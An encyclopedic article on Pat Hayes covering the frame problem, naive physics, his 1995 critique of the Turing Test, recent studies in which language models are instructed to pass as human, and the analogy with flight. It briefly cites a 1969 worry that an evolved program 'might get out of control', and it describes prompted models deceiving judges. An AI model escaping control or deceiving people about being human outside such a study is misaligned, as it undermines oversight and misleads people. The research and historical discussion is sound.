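# Pat Hayes on the Turing Test and the risk of human extinction from AI

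## Hayes's career and his work on representing common-sense knowledge

Patrick J. Hayes, a British computer scientist born in 1944, argued with Kenneth Ford in 1995 that the Turing Test, in which a judge communicating by text tries to tell a machine from a person, harms research in artificial intelligence. He later put the probability that badly made AI will drive humanity extinct at zero, in answer to Alexander Kruel, who began interviewing researchers about the risks of AI in 2011. Debate about extinction mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people, and its possible successors. When Kruel interviewed him, Hayes had spent some forty years on knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts about the world so that a program can reason with them.

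Hayes earned a degree in mathematics at Cambridge in 1966 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1973, with a thesis on automatic theorem proving. He taught at Essex until 1980, moved to the United States in 1981, and held a chair in cognitive science at Rochester until 1985. He then worked in industrial laboratories at Schlumberger in Palo Alto, Xerox PARC, and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, where he directed the western branch of CYC, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence from 1991 to 1993. He moved to the University of Illinois in 1992 and in 1996 to the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola, Florida, where he became emeritus in 2009.

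### Situations, fluents and actions

Hayes wrote his best-known paper, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), with John McCarthy, who had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. It came out four years before Hayes's doctorate. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that some course of action would achieve its goal. They divided intelligence into a heuristic part, which searches for a solution, and an epistemological part, a description of the world from which the solution follows. They devoted the paper to the epistemological part, while most researchers were working on search.

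Its opening pages touch on both of Hayes's later subjects. McCarthy and Hayes accepted that a machine able to pass for a human for half an hour would count as generally intelligent, but thought that aiming at this would distract researchers with "superficial aspects of human behaviour". They also considered breeding an intelligent program by simulated natural selection, which they called dangerous because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence "might get out of control". This remark is in slight tension with Hayes's later estimate of zero risk of human extinction, but does not contradict it, since losing control of a program falls well short of extinction.

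The formalism, which goes by the name of the situation calculus, has few parts. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one in full, so the user of the calculus writes down partial facts about situations. For this McCarthy and Hayes used fluents, which are facts that can change, or more exactly functions whose value depends on the situation. For instance, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and it may be false of the same place a situation later. Actions lead from one situation to the next: result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that comes about when person p carries out action σ, starting in s. Their law for opening a safe with a key, with the symbols renamed and reordered for ease of reading, is:

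at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))

In words, if p is at the safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from p unlocking it with that key. Since result(p, σ, s) is itself a situation, another action can start from it, and a plan becomes a chain of nested expressions. To find a plan, the program looks for a chain that provably ends in a situation where the goal holds. None of the situations in the chain has to occur. In their example, a Mr. Smith has been offered $250 for his car and can work out enough about the situation in which he accepts to decide against it.

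### The frame problem

The trouble showed up in a very small example, when McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that someone who looks up a friend's telephone number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. They started from the obvious premises that the caller has a telephone and a directory, the directory lists the friend, the friend is at home, the caller learns a number by looking it up, and dialling the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. These premises were not enough for the proof, because they did not rule out the telephone disappearing, or the friend going out, while the caller was looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes patched the proof by adding that the caller still has the telephone and the friend is still at home after the look-up, and admitted that the patch was "quite ad hoc".

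In its original technical sense, the frame problem is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Hayes later wrote, in a passage Lenhart Schubert quotes in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, that there ought to be some "economical and principled way of succinctly saying what changes an action makes", but that there seemed to be no way except the long list of unchanged facts. McCarthy described the problem in nearly the same terms in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), using the example of moving and painting blocks. Moving a block does not normally change any block's colour, and painting one does not change any block's position, but a designer has to write both facts down.

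Frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged, are manageable when there are only two actions. A household with 20 actions and 100 fluents, however, has 2,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes two fluents, 40 axioms describe all the changes, and the designer must also write 1,960 frame axioms for the remaining pairs. One states that opening the safe does not move the kettle, and another that boiling the kettle leaves the safe shut. Adding a twenty-first action requires two more axioms about change and 98 more frame axioms.

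The natural remedy is a default rule that a fact stays as it was unless there is a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy and Hayes sketched a rule like this using an operator meaning "normally", but warned that the idea might prove useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that classical logic cannot accommodate such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A default has to give way to exceptions, such as someone moving a block into a pot of paint. McCarthy and others therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a problem with them, known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred, who should die. But a logic that only minimizes unexplained changes also allows a story in which the gun becomes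 unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each story contains one departure from the default, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 stayed within ordinary logic. Reiter wrote one axiom for each fluent, where the older method had needed one for nearly every pair. His successor-state axioms all have the same shape:

F holds after action a ⇔ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

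Under the axiom for the safe, the safe is open after an action if and only if either the action was opening it with a key that fits, or it was already open and the action was not closing it. Painting the wall appears in neither clause, so it leaves the safe as it was, without a separate axiom for that case. Describing the household now takes 100 axioms that together cover the 40 effects, instead of 2,000, plus some short ones about when each action is possible and which actions are distinct. Adding an action that changes two fluents requires editing two axioms.

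The "if and only if" assumes that the designer has listed every way in which the fluent can change. If the designer forgot about drills, the theory implies that a safe stays shut after a burglar has drilled it open. Schubert, whose own method rests on a similar assumption, conceded in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* that there may be no uniform way of deciding which agents can affect which fluents in a given domain. Computing time is also a problem. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separated the representational problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from an inferential one that remains. A program that tracks all 100 fluents through ten actions still has to carry 98 unchanged values across each step, which takes 980 small inferences in total. Later formalisms deal with much of this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the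 technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

### The quarrel over what the problem is

Philosophers had meanwhile taken up the phrase and given it a much wider meaning. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett told a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the wheels, when the bomb goes off. The third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the door listing thousands of implications to ignore until it too is destroyed.

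Dennett knew that McCarthy and Hayes had meant something narrower, and apologised for taking their term. He reasonably argued that if every solution to the narrow problem just moves the difficulty to another part of the system, the name might as well refer to the difficulty. His other example is a midnight snack. Someone who makes a turkey sandwich relies on countless facts that never come to mind (beer that is in the glass is no longer in the bottle, mayonnaise does not dissolve knives) and would change the plan at once on hearing that the turkey was poisoned. Somehow that person can draw on the right facts, out of trillions, within seconds. Jerry Fodor, also a philosopher of mind, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought no rule could fix in advance what bears on a decision, just as none could fix which observations will matter to a scientific theory.

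In "What the Frame Problem Is and Isn't" (1987), Hayes wrote that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Eric Lormand's survey article *Frame Problem* records that Hayes and McDermott both protested that the philosophers' puzzles had no connection with the original frame problem.

Dennett's own robots support Hayes's view. The frame problem concerns non-effects, but the first robot missed an effect of its action. The second correctly proved a non-effect, that the walls would keep their colour, but failed because it spent its time on the proof. The bomb would still go off if that robot had flawless successor-state axioms, so its problem is not a shortage of economical frame axioms. Hayes's view is also supported by the fact that the original problem arises only for people who describe change in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers who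 build robots without such descriptions do not encounter it in their daily work, though those robots still have to attend to the right things.

Fodor's best argument is against the solution itself. Default rules and successor-state axioms are short because most actions leave most things alone, but whether that is true depends on which properties one counts. Fodor invented a contrived property to show this. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on, so anyone who unplugs the refrigerator changes every particle in the universe. A logician can describe this effect concisely, but Fodor's objection is that someone had to leave fridgeons out of the vocabulary, and the logic gives no grounds for doing so. Relevance raises the same problem. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the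 cupboard, the relevant effect is that part of the shelf is now bare. A designer could write rules for telling the two contexts apart, but those rules would need a way to pick out the features that identify a context, and the critic Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress there. On this view, most of the intelligence in the household example above came from the person who chose the 100 fluents and decided what could affect what.

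Hayes seems to be right about how the term should be used. The usage mattered because, as Dennett observed, opponents of AI were tempted to cite the frame problem as the field's cause of death, and the problem Hayes had named turned out to be soluble. The philosophers have the better case about the difficulty that remained. It is unlikely to have surprised Hayes, since the 1969 paper discusses it under a separate heading directly after the passage on frames. There the paper lists ways the telephone call might fail, such as a missing page, an inked-out number, or a friend who has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes remarked that one can add to such a list indefinitely, and that AI would need some formalism to cope with this.

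### Naive physics

Hayes's next large project started from his complaint that researchers in knowledge representation kept formalising toy problems, such as a few blocks on a table or a monkey reaching for bananas. In the "Naive Physics Manifesto", which he wrote in 1978, he proposed that they formalise most of what ordinary people know about the everyday physical world, in clusters of closely connected concepts, and consider later what program would use it. "Naive" meant that the theory should capture what people believe, including beliefs that a physicist would reject, such as the belief that sucking is a kind of force.

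Hayes argued for large theories partly because a symbol's meaning depends on the axioms that use it. If a theory has only a dozen axioms about the symbol "on", many relations besides being on top of something will satisfy them all, and the symbol means "on" only to the person who typed it. Each further axiom connecting it with weight, support, falling and touching rules out some of these unintended meanings. A toy theory can solve its toy problem without ruling them out.

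Hayes's paper "Naive Physics I: Ontology for Liquids" illustrates his approach. A brick remains one object when somebody moves it, but two cups of water emptied into a jug are no longer two separate objects, even though no water has been lost. Hayes distinguished a particular piece of liquid, which stays the same piece wherever it flows, from the liquid in a certain place, which can persist while its substance changes, as a river does. He described events as "histories", pieces of space-time bounded in both space and time. Pouring tea, for example, consists of a shrinking body of tea in the pot, a falling stream, and a growing body of tea in the cup, and the theory has to give the rules for how such pieces fit together. Histories also make the frame problem somewhat easier. What happens inside the teapot cannot affect the bath upstairs unless another history links them, so nobody needs an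 axiom relating the two. The theorist still has to work out which histories touch, which can also be hard.

McCarthy shared Hayes's ambition but disliked his approach. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he judged the manifesto to be "on the wrong track" because tubes of space-time complicate most everyday reasoning for no benefit, though he conceded that a better framework was not obvious. One of his counterexamples was again about telephones. Two pairs of people may hold separate conversations between the same two places at the same time, and a theory has to distinguish the conversations even though nothing spatial separates them.

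Few people took up Hayes's invitation on the scale he intended, and later work on common-sense physics mostly retreated to small, self-contained domains. Murray Shanahan, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, wrote out the knowledge involved in cracking an egg "in the spirit of" the manifesto, and complained that most logicians preferred inventing new logics to using them. That this one task took a whole research paper suggests how large the full project would be. CYC attempted the full project, but Jarek Gryz, in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, reports harsh criticism of its results in view of the huge resources that went into it. Hayes may still have been right about what was wrong with toy problems, but his solution turned out to require a great deal of work.

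### Logic as an account of meaning

The manifesto rested on a view of what logic is for, which Hayes had set out in "In Defence of Logic" (1977). Logic was out of favour in AI at the time, largely because general-purpose theorem provers were so slow. Hayes replied that this was a complaint about a search method, since logic does not dictate the order in which a program draws its conclusions, or even require it to store anything resembling a formula. Logic supplies a theory of meaning, a precise account of how the world would have to be for a given expression to be true. Any scheme for representing knowledge needs such an account, because without one nobody can tell whether two databases agree, or whether an inference preserves truth or adds an unstated assumption. Most rival notations came with diagrams and suggestive English labels instead, and Hayes found that much of what they could express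 was first-order logic in another form.

McDermott had worked in the same tradition, which is partly why his "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) caused such a stir. It criticized the plan of writing down the knowledge first and the program afterwards. A researcher following that plan has to check axioms without a program, and deduction makes this possible because it determines what follows from them. But McDermott argued that most everyday inference is not deduction. A doctor who infers measles from a rash has found a good explanation, but the conclusion could be false even if every premise is true. The same is true of choosing a plan or guessing a motive. Non-monotonic logic was meant to formalize such inferences too, but the shooting problem had shown that it could go badly wrong. If the axioms do not determine what a reasoner should conclude, they are not yet a theory, and building the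 program may be the only way to judge them.

Hayes answered in the same issue of the journal with "A Critique of Pure Treason". Other commentators took intermediate positions. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott that most reasoning is not deductive, but was not persuaded that this meant giving up the attractions of the logicists' method. McDermott's objection seriously weakens the manifesto, which depended on postponing the program, but weakens the argument of 1977 much less. Someone can accept that diagnosis is not deduction and still want to know what the entry "has measles" in a database means, and under what conditions it would be false.

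Hayes applied that more modest claim to engineering through two standards. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is a format for publishing data on the web as three-part statements, such as "Pensacola – is in – Florida", and Hayes was a main author of its formal semantics. The semantics defines an interpretation as any assignment of things to names and of relations to the middle terms, and counts a statement as true under an interpretation if the relation holds between the two things. One set of statements entails another if every interpretation that makes all of the first true also makes the second true. This determines which conclusions any software can safely draw from the data. The statement about Pensacola entails that something is in Florida, but software can conclude that Florida contains Pensacola only if someone has also published how "contains" relates to "is in". The semantics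 does not specify how a program should search for conclusions, and it cannot guarantee that two publishers who write "Pensacola" mean the same city. Common Logic, an international standard that Hayes designed mainly with the philosopher Christopher Menzel, similarly gives several notations for full first-order logic a shared semantics, so that a translation between them can preserve meaning exactly.

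Today's leading AI systems are based very little on this work. They are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and whatever they have learned about safes, telephones and spilled tea comes from that training rather than from axioms that people wrote.

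## The argument that the Turing Test harms AI

Hayes had criticized AI researchers' everyday work on toy problems, and in 1995 he turned to the goal behind it. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, he and Kenneth Ford, who worked at the Florida institute that Hayes joined a year later, argued that the Turing Test had helped to start the field but was now damaging its reputation and its research, and belonged in "the history books". They were attacking the test as a definite research goal, which is how they thought Turing had meant it. They quoted a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass the test.

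### The imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) through a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them both typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He meant these questions to replace "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

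Most readers take Turing to mean that a machine and a human should each try to convince the judge that they are the human. Hayes and Ford called this the species test. They pointed out that Turing never announced a change of rules, and that on a literal reading a machine and a woman each try to convince the judge that they are the woman. They thought this version, the gender test, rather clever, because the judge is thinking about differences between women and men and has no reason to suspect a machine.

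Turing's text does not settle the matter. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, which would be odd ways to find out someone's sex. He also later restated the problem with "the part of B being taken by a man", which removes the woman. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test*, a survey of the first fifty years of debate, suggest that he wanted to compare a man and a machine fairly, by giving both the task of pretending to be a woman.

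Hayes and Ford misreported Turing's scoring. They wrote that he proposed a limit of "say, 10 minutes" and wanted a machine that could take the man's place successfully 70% of the time. Turing actually predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, so a machine that fooled three judges in ten would have fulfilled the prediction. He came closest to setting a pass mark, rather than making a forecast, when he compared the machine with the man. If judges are right in 60% of games against a man, a machine does well when they are right in no more than 60% of games against it.

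The misreading is common. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test* how the organisers of an event on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death used the same forecast to declare that a chatbot had passed the test. The chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving.

### Looking for the absence of a difference

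The most technical objection in the 1995 paper comes from experimental psychology, where students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by failing to detect a difference. The Turing Test is such an experiment, because a machine passes when judges fail to tell it from a person. The judges may just not have looked hard enough, or may have looked in the wrong place.

Suppose that judges would identify a machine correctly 55% of the time in the long run, slightly better than chance. An experimenter runs 100 games and applies the usual 5% significance test. Pure guessing would give 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the result is significant only if judges are right about 60 times or more (or about 40 times or fewer). Judges who are right 55% of the time in the long run reach that score only about one time in six. Otherwise the experimenter finds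 no significant difference, and a careless one announces that the machine has passed. The experimenter would need about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anyone who wants the machine to pass therefore has a reason to run a small study.

Two studies from 2026 show how this works in practice. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They decided beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed. But this result is also compatible with judges who are right about two times in three. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a program to imitate one of themselves in conversation with friends and colleagues, who preferred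 it to a human impersonator in 7 games out of 10. They were more cautious and called the result suggestive, since ten games are too few to distinguish that rate from guessing.

Statisticians can address this with an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses in advance a margin around 50% that is too small to matter, say five percentage points either way, and the machine passes only if the data rule out a rate outside it. A small sample makes passing harder because it leaves a wider range of rates plausible. Even if judges are purely guessing, the machine needs roughly 860 games for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin, or about 215 with a ten-point margin. Reporting the pass rate with its margin of error has much of the same benefit. Either method fixes the statistical problem, but the result still describes only the judges who took part and the questions they thought to ask.

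### Judges, impostors and partial success

Hayes and Ford thought this dependence on the judge was unavoidable. The linguist Robin Lakoff had shown that adult American women tend to use more colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would usually say red. A judge in the gender test who knows this will listen for it, so a good player has to know it too. The same applies to every other difference researchers may discover, so the test has no stable end point.

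Judges' standards also shift over time. When ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot, appeared in the 1960s, some people found it quite human. Judges in the later Loebner competition identified programs as machines at the first hint of a resemblance to ELIZA. This annual contest, which ran from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot and offered $25,000 and $100,000 for programs that passed versions of the Turing Test. According to Temtsin and colleagues, no program ever won the larger prizes. Some Loebner judges rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

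Hayes had worried since his 1969 paper with McCarthy that imitating people would distract researchers with superficial things, and the competition gave him examples. One winning program mistyped words, then backspaced and corrected them at human typing speed. In the species test, a machine must persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine, so it must hide any talent that people lack and constantly monitor the impression it makes. Turing imagined a player who takes thirty seconds over an addition sum and, in the printed text, gets it wrong by a hundred. Hayes and Ford concluded that passing requires "an artificial con artist".

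They also complained that the test detects only complete success. They thought a man who failed to seem feminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose, so researchers could not use the test to tell whether they were getting closer. Their misreading of the 70% figure matters here, because Turing's forecast was about partial success, and experimenters can report how often a machine fools the judges. Their argument still gives some reason to doubt that a rising score means rising intelligence, since, as they observed, a person can have a great intellectual talent and still be poor at conversation or debate.

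The charge of circularity is weaker. The charge is that passing the test is supposed to be evidence of "human conversational competence", but that competence is defined only as the ability to pass. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the test as a definition, but Hayes and Ford acknowledged that Turing did not. One can also describe conversational competence without referring to the test, for instance as the ability to follow a story or notice a joke, and then check whether machines that have it do better in the test.

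They added that this quality could not be characteristic of humanity anyway, because one player must be judged a machine and so "half the human population would fail". This is a mistake, because how often people lose depends on the machine they play against. Each game in the species test has one human and one machine, so if the judges always spot the machine, no human fails. If the judges are guessing, humans lose half of the games, but each person would win about as often as they lose, so half of humanity would not fail.

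### Whether the test did any harm

Besides objecting to the test's design, Hayes and Ford argued that it harmed AI by leading the field to disown its own successes. Expert systems, which gave advice on a narrow subject, had done very well as a technology, yet people called them "brittle" because they worked only on the subject they were made for, a limit few people would complain about in any other machine. Cameras, photocopiers and cars used AI techniques, but hardly anyone called them AI. Researchers in computer vision had a well-defined subject of their own and tended to drift away from a field whose official goal was a complete artificial person. Outsiders judged AI by its supposed goal. Frederick Allen wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1994 that traditional AI was "a backwater at best", and complained that no program could converse convincingly on even a single subject. Hayes and Ford replied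 that a truly humanlike program would be nearly useless, since there is no shortage of humans. They used the history of flight to explain what AI should aim at instead.

Their evidence for harm is thin. A textbook definition, a magazine article and some impressions of the profession do not show that anyone chose worse research because of the test. They remarked that a researcher who declared passing it an immediate goal would probably not be taken seriously, which suggests that it was not guiding much research by 1995. There were also practical reasons to call expert systems brittle. A medical program that gives a confident answer about a case outside its competence is a problem for its users regardless of the Turing Test. The damage to AI's reputation is easier to believe, since Allen did judge the field in this way.

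In a coda, Hayes and Ford partly took back their verdict. They thought Turing was too careful a writer to have chosen sexual identity at random as the subject of his game. He was gay at a time when homosexuality was a crime in England, and after his prosecution he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. They suspected that he wanted the test to be about what it means to be human. Anyone who seriously tried to write a program as good as a man at pretending to be a woman would have to think very hard about the complications of life in a human society. If that was what Turing meant, they wrote, "we need not reject it as our ultimate goal".

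This is speculation. Saygin and colleagues' explanation, that the test is a fair comparison between two impostors, fits the text without appealing to Turing's life. The coda also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, because a program that passed the gender test would still have done so by deceiving the judge.

### Defences of the test

Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, had already answered the charge that the test rewards deception. Someone who has exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime has no doubt that the pen-pal has a mind, even though they have never met. If the pen-pal turned out to be a machine, Harnad argued, it would be arbitrary to abandon that belief for that reason alone, because nobody can observe another person's mind directly either. Harnad's standard was performance that no judge could tell from a human's over a lifetime. Harnad therefore dismissed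 percentages as "numerology" and the Loebner competition as scientifically trivial. Harnad thought that a full test should also cover what people can do with physical objects.

A lifetime of letters would defeat most simple tricks, but it makes the statistical problem worse, since no experiment of finite length can show that a machine would fool every judge for a lifetime. Harnad also assumed that AI should aim at human-scale performance, which Hayes and Ford denied. Someone could agree that the mechanical pen-pal has a mind and still see no reason to build it.

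In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) defended the test's ability to expose machines. His judge first asks a sample of people to rate, for example, how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a glamorous actress or of a teddy bear, or how well dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. The judge then asks both players the same questions and identifies the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's as the human. People answer easily because they draw on associations from a lifetime in a human body, and French held that no machine without such a life could answer as they do.

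This procedure makes the result depend much less on how clever the judge is. But French agreed with Hayes and Ford about the test's value. It would exclude anyone or anything that had not lived an ordinary human life, however intelligent, including many people from other cultures or with disabilities. He compared it to a strength test that requires lifting a 5,000-pound rock, which would certainly prove that someone was strong but which nobody will ever pass.

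French's confidence that machines would fail now looks misplaced. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* describes a fairly simple program that used how often words occur together in text to give humanlike answers to his own examples, including Flugly. Much of what people learn through their bodies evidently ends up in what they write.

Proudfoot (2024) argues in *The Turing Test* that critics often attack something Turing did not propose. Turing set no duration for the game, and he regarded success as sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so an expert system that fails has not been shown to lack intelligence. Proudfoot answers the complaint that the test is too narrowly human by suggesting that humans may be the standard for what "thinking" means, as a metal bar in Paris once was for the metre. An experimenter can also make the test easier or harder by changing the age or linguistic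 ability of the human player, which allows for partial success. Proudfoot has elsewhere defended a reading on which a machine thinks if people respond to it in the game as a thinking thing, which would make dependence on the judge part of the idea.

Proudfoot is right that failing the test proves nothing, so we can't infer that a machine is not intelligent because it is not humanlike. Her point is a weaker reply to Hayes and Ford, who objected to using the test as a goal, because a sufficient condition can be a very poor goal, as French's rock example shows.

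### Machines that pass

For decades all of this was theoretical, because no machine came close. That changed with large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results were first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competing against a machine. The judge chatted with both players at once on a split screen and after five minutes had to say which was human. The researchers instructed every language model to convince the judge that it was human. In some games they also gave it a persona prompt, telling it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA to check that the judges could recognise a machine at all.

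The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

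The objection about looking for nothing mostly doesn't apply to GPT-4.5's score with the persona. Judges in both groups chose it over the real human significantly more often than chance, so they did respond to a difference, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa's 56% is closer to an ordinary null result, and the comparison with ELIZA gives only limited reassurance, because judges who spot ELIZA three times in four can detect a crude imitation but might still miss a subtle difference. In a further 396 games lasting fifteen minutes each, with both language models again using the persona, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

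Temtsin and colleagues, by contrast, found that only one judge in 37 mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They removed the time limit and used a game in which a man imitates a woman as the benchmark. They suggest that models may have succeeded in other studies because the games were short. The fifteen-minute games count against this, as do the Finnish ones, which had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The model's age and instructions seem likelier explanations, since GPT-4o without a persona also lost about four games in five to the humans in Jones and Bergen's study.

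The same figures refute the claim that half of humanity would fail. A human loses whenever the machine wins, so people failed 21% of the time against GPT-4o and 73% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona. The average over all 1,023 games was 47%, but it would have been quite different with other opponents.

The experiment strongly supports Hayes and Ford on deception and the role of the judge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model any more intelligent. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because some judges thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. A player's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human. The test can therefore produce a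 graded score, contrary to the 1995 paper, but the score does not track intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures humanlikeness instead.

A different kind of judge can also reverse the result. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) paired short answers written by people with answers written by GPT-5 and asked judges to tell them apart. On a scale where zero means guessing, human judges scored 0.27 when asked to pick the human answer and 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 2 on both tasks, relying on cues such as punctuation and typing errors. These were not live conversations, but the texts contained plenty of evidence that most people failed to use, so a test with only human judges would have badly underestimated how much the human and machine answers differed.

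Some of what Hayes and Ford expected has not happened. They thought judges would become better at spotting machines as AI progressed, much as doctors learn to recognise subtle symptoms. But Zhao and colleagues found that people did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, and in Jones and Bergen's experiment frequent users of chatbots were no better than anyone else. In the Finnish study, judges who relied on style were wrong more often than right, often because they took colloquial language as a sign of a human.

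Hayes and Ford also suggested in their 1995 paper that computers might never be able to converse like humans. Language models can now do so in quarter-hour conversations with strangers, though nobody has yet tried anything like Harnad's lifetime of letters. Hayes and Ford's case did not depend on this suggestion. They said that AI would not have failed if human conversation stayed beyond computers, because imitating people was the wrong goal.

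## The comparison with flight and the purpose of AI

Hayes and Ford used the history of aviation to argue against imitating people. They made this argument in the section "On Computational Wings" of the 1995 paper, and reused the title for a 1998 article in a *Scientific American* special issue.

### The argument from flight

For centuries, according to Hayes and Ford, artificial flight meant making a machine that flew like a bird. Inventors added beaks and feathers and tried to build flapping wings, an idea found in Leonardo's notebooks and again in a 1911 textbook on aircraft design. Hayes and Ford thought this approach made sense, because nobody knew how birds stayed up and inventors could copy as much as possible to find out which parts mattered. But progress became rapid only when engineers stopped imitating birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated lift, lateral stability,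 pitch and yaw control, and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launching catapults. Aerodynamics also advanced quickly once there were working machines to experiment on, and it explains how both gulls' wings and metal wings work.

The argument about AI is similar. When Turing was writing, people were the only model for machine thought, as birds had once been the only model for flight. Engineers found the general principles of flight after they stopped trying to copy birds. Thought also has general principles, which apply to circuits as well as nerve cells. AI researchers should therefore look for those principles and use them to build useful machines, and stop trying to build something that could pass for a person.

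The argument is much stronger against imitation as a goal than against imitation as a method. An engineer who wants to carry passengers across an ocean has no reason to care whether the aircraft resembles an albatross, but might still learn something from watching albatrosses.

The Wrights did watch birds. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of May 1900 to an older aviation engineer, Wilbur reported that buzzards seemed to regain their balance in gusts by twisting the tips of their wings. In *Observations on Soaring*, notes from about 1900, he observed that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, have more trouble in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold them level. The brothers controlled their own aircraft by twisting its wings, but it is harder to say whether they got the idea from birds. Wilbur had already flown a kite with twisting wings in 1899, and Orville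 insisted in a letter of 1941 that they had worked out their principles before recognising some of them in birds. Wilbur wrote his letter much closer to the events, but he didn't record in it where the idea came from.

The Wrights also drew on the work of Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders Hayes and Ford cite as a late case of copying birds. Lilienthal had published tables of the lift from curved surfaces in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The Wrights designed their first gliders from his figures, and built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements after the gliders disappointed them. Hayes and Ford's statement that the airfoil "was not discovered in nature" is too strong, because Lilienthal took the curve from birds' wings. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* supports their larger point, arguing that designers' often unconscious attachment to the example of birds repeatedly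 held aircraft back. On this evidence, imitating birds was a poor goal, but birds were a decent source of ideas as long as somebody tested each idea separately.

Hayes and Ford also doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch, and thought that birds had talents which would "probably always escape technology". This still looked reasonable when Hadhazy (2013) wrote, in *In the Future, Airplane Wings Will Flap*, that ordinary aircraft rarely matched a pigeon at swooping and perching. But in 2021 William Roderick, Mark Cutkosky and David Lentink described a drone that lands on branches with legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's, and in 2022 Raphael Zufferey and colleagues reported a flapping robot that flies to a branch and grips it with a claw. Both teams succeeded by copying birds. This does little to weaken the argument about goals, since airlines don't need aircraft that can perch.

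### Whether thought has an aerodynamics

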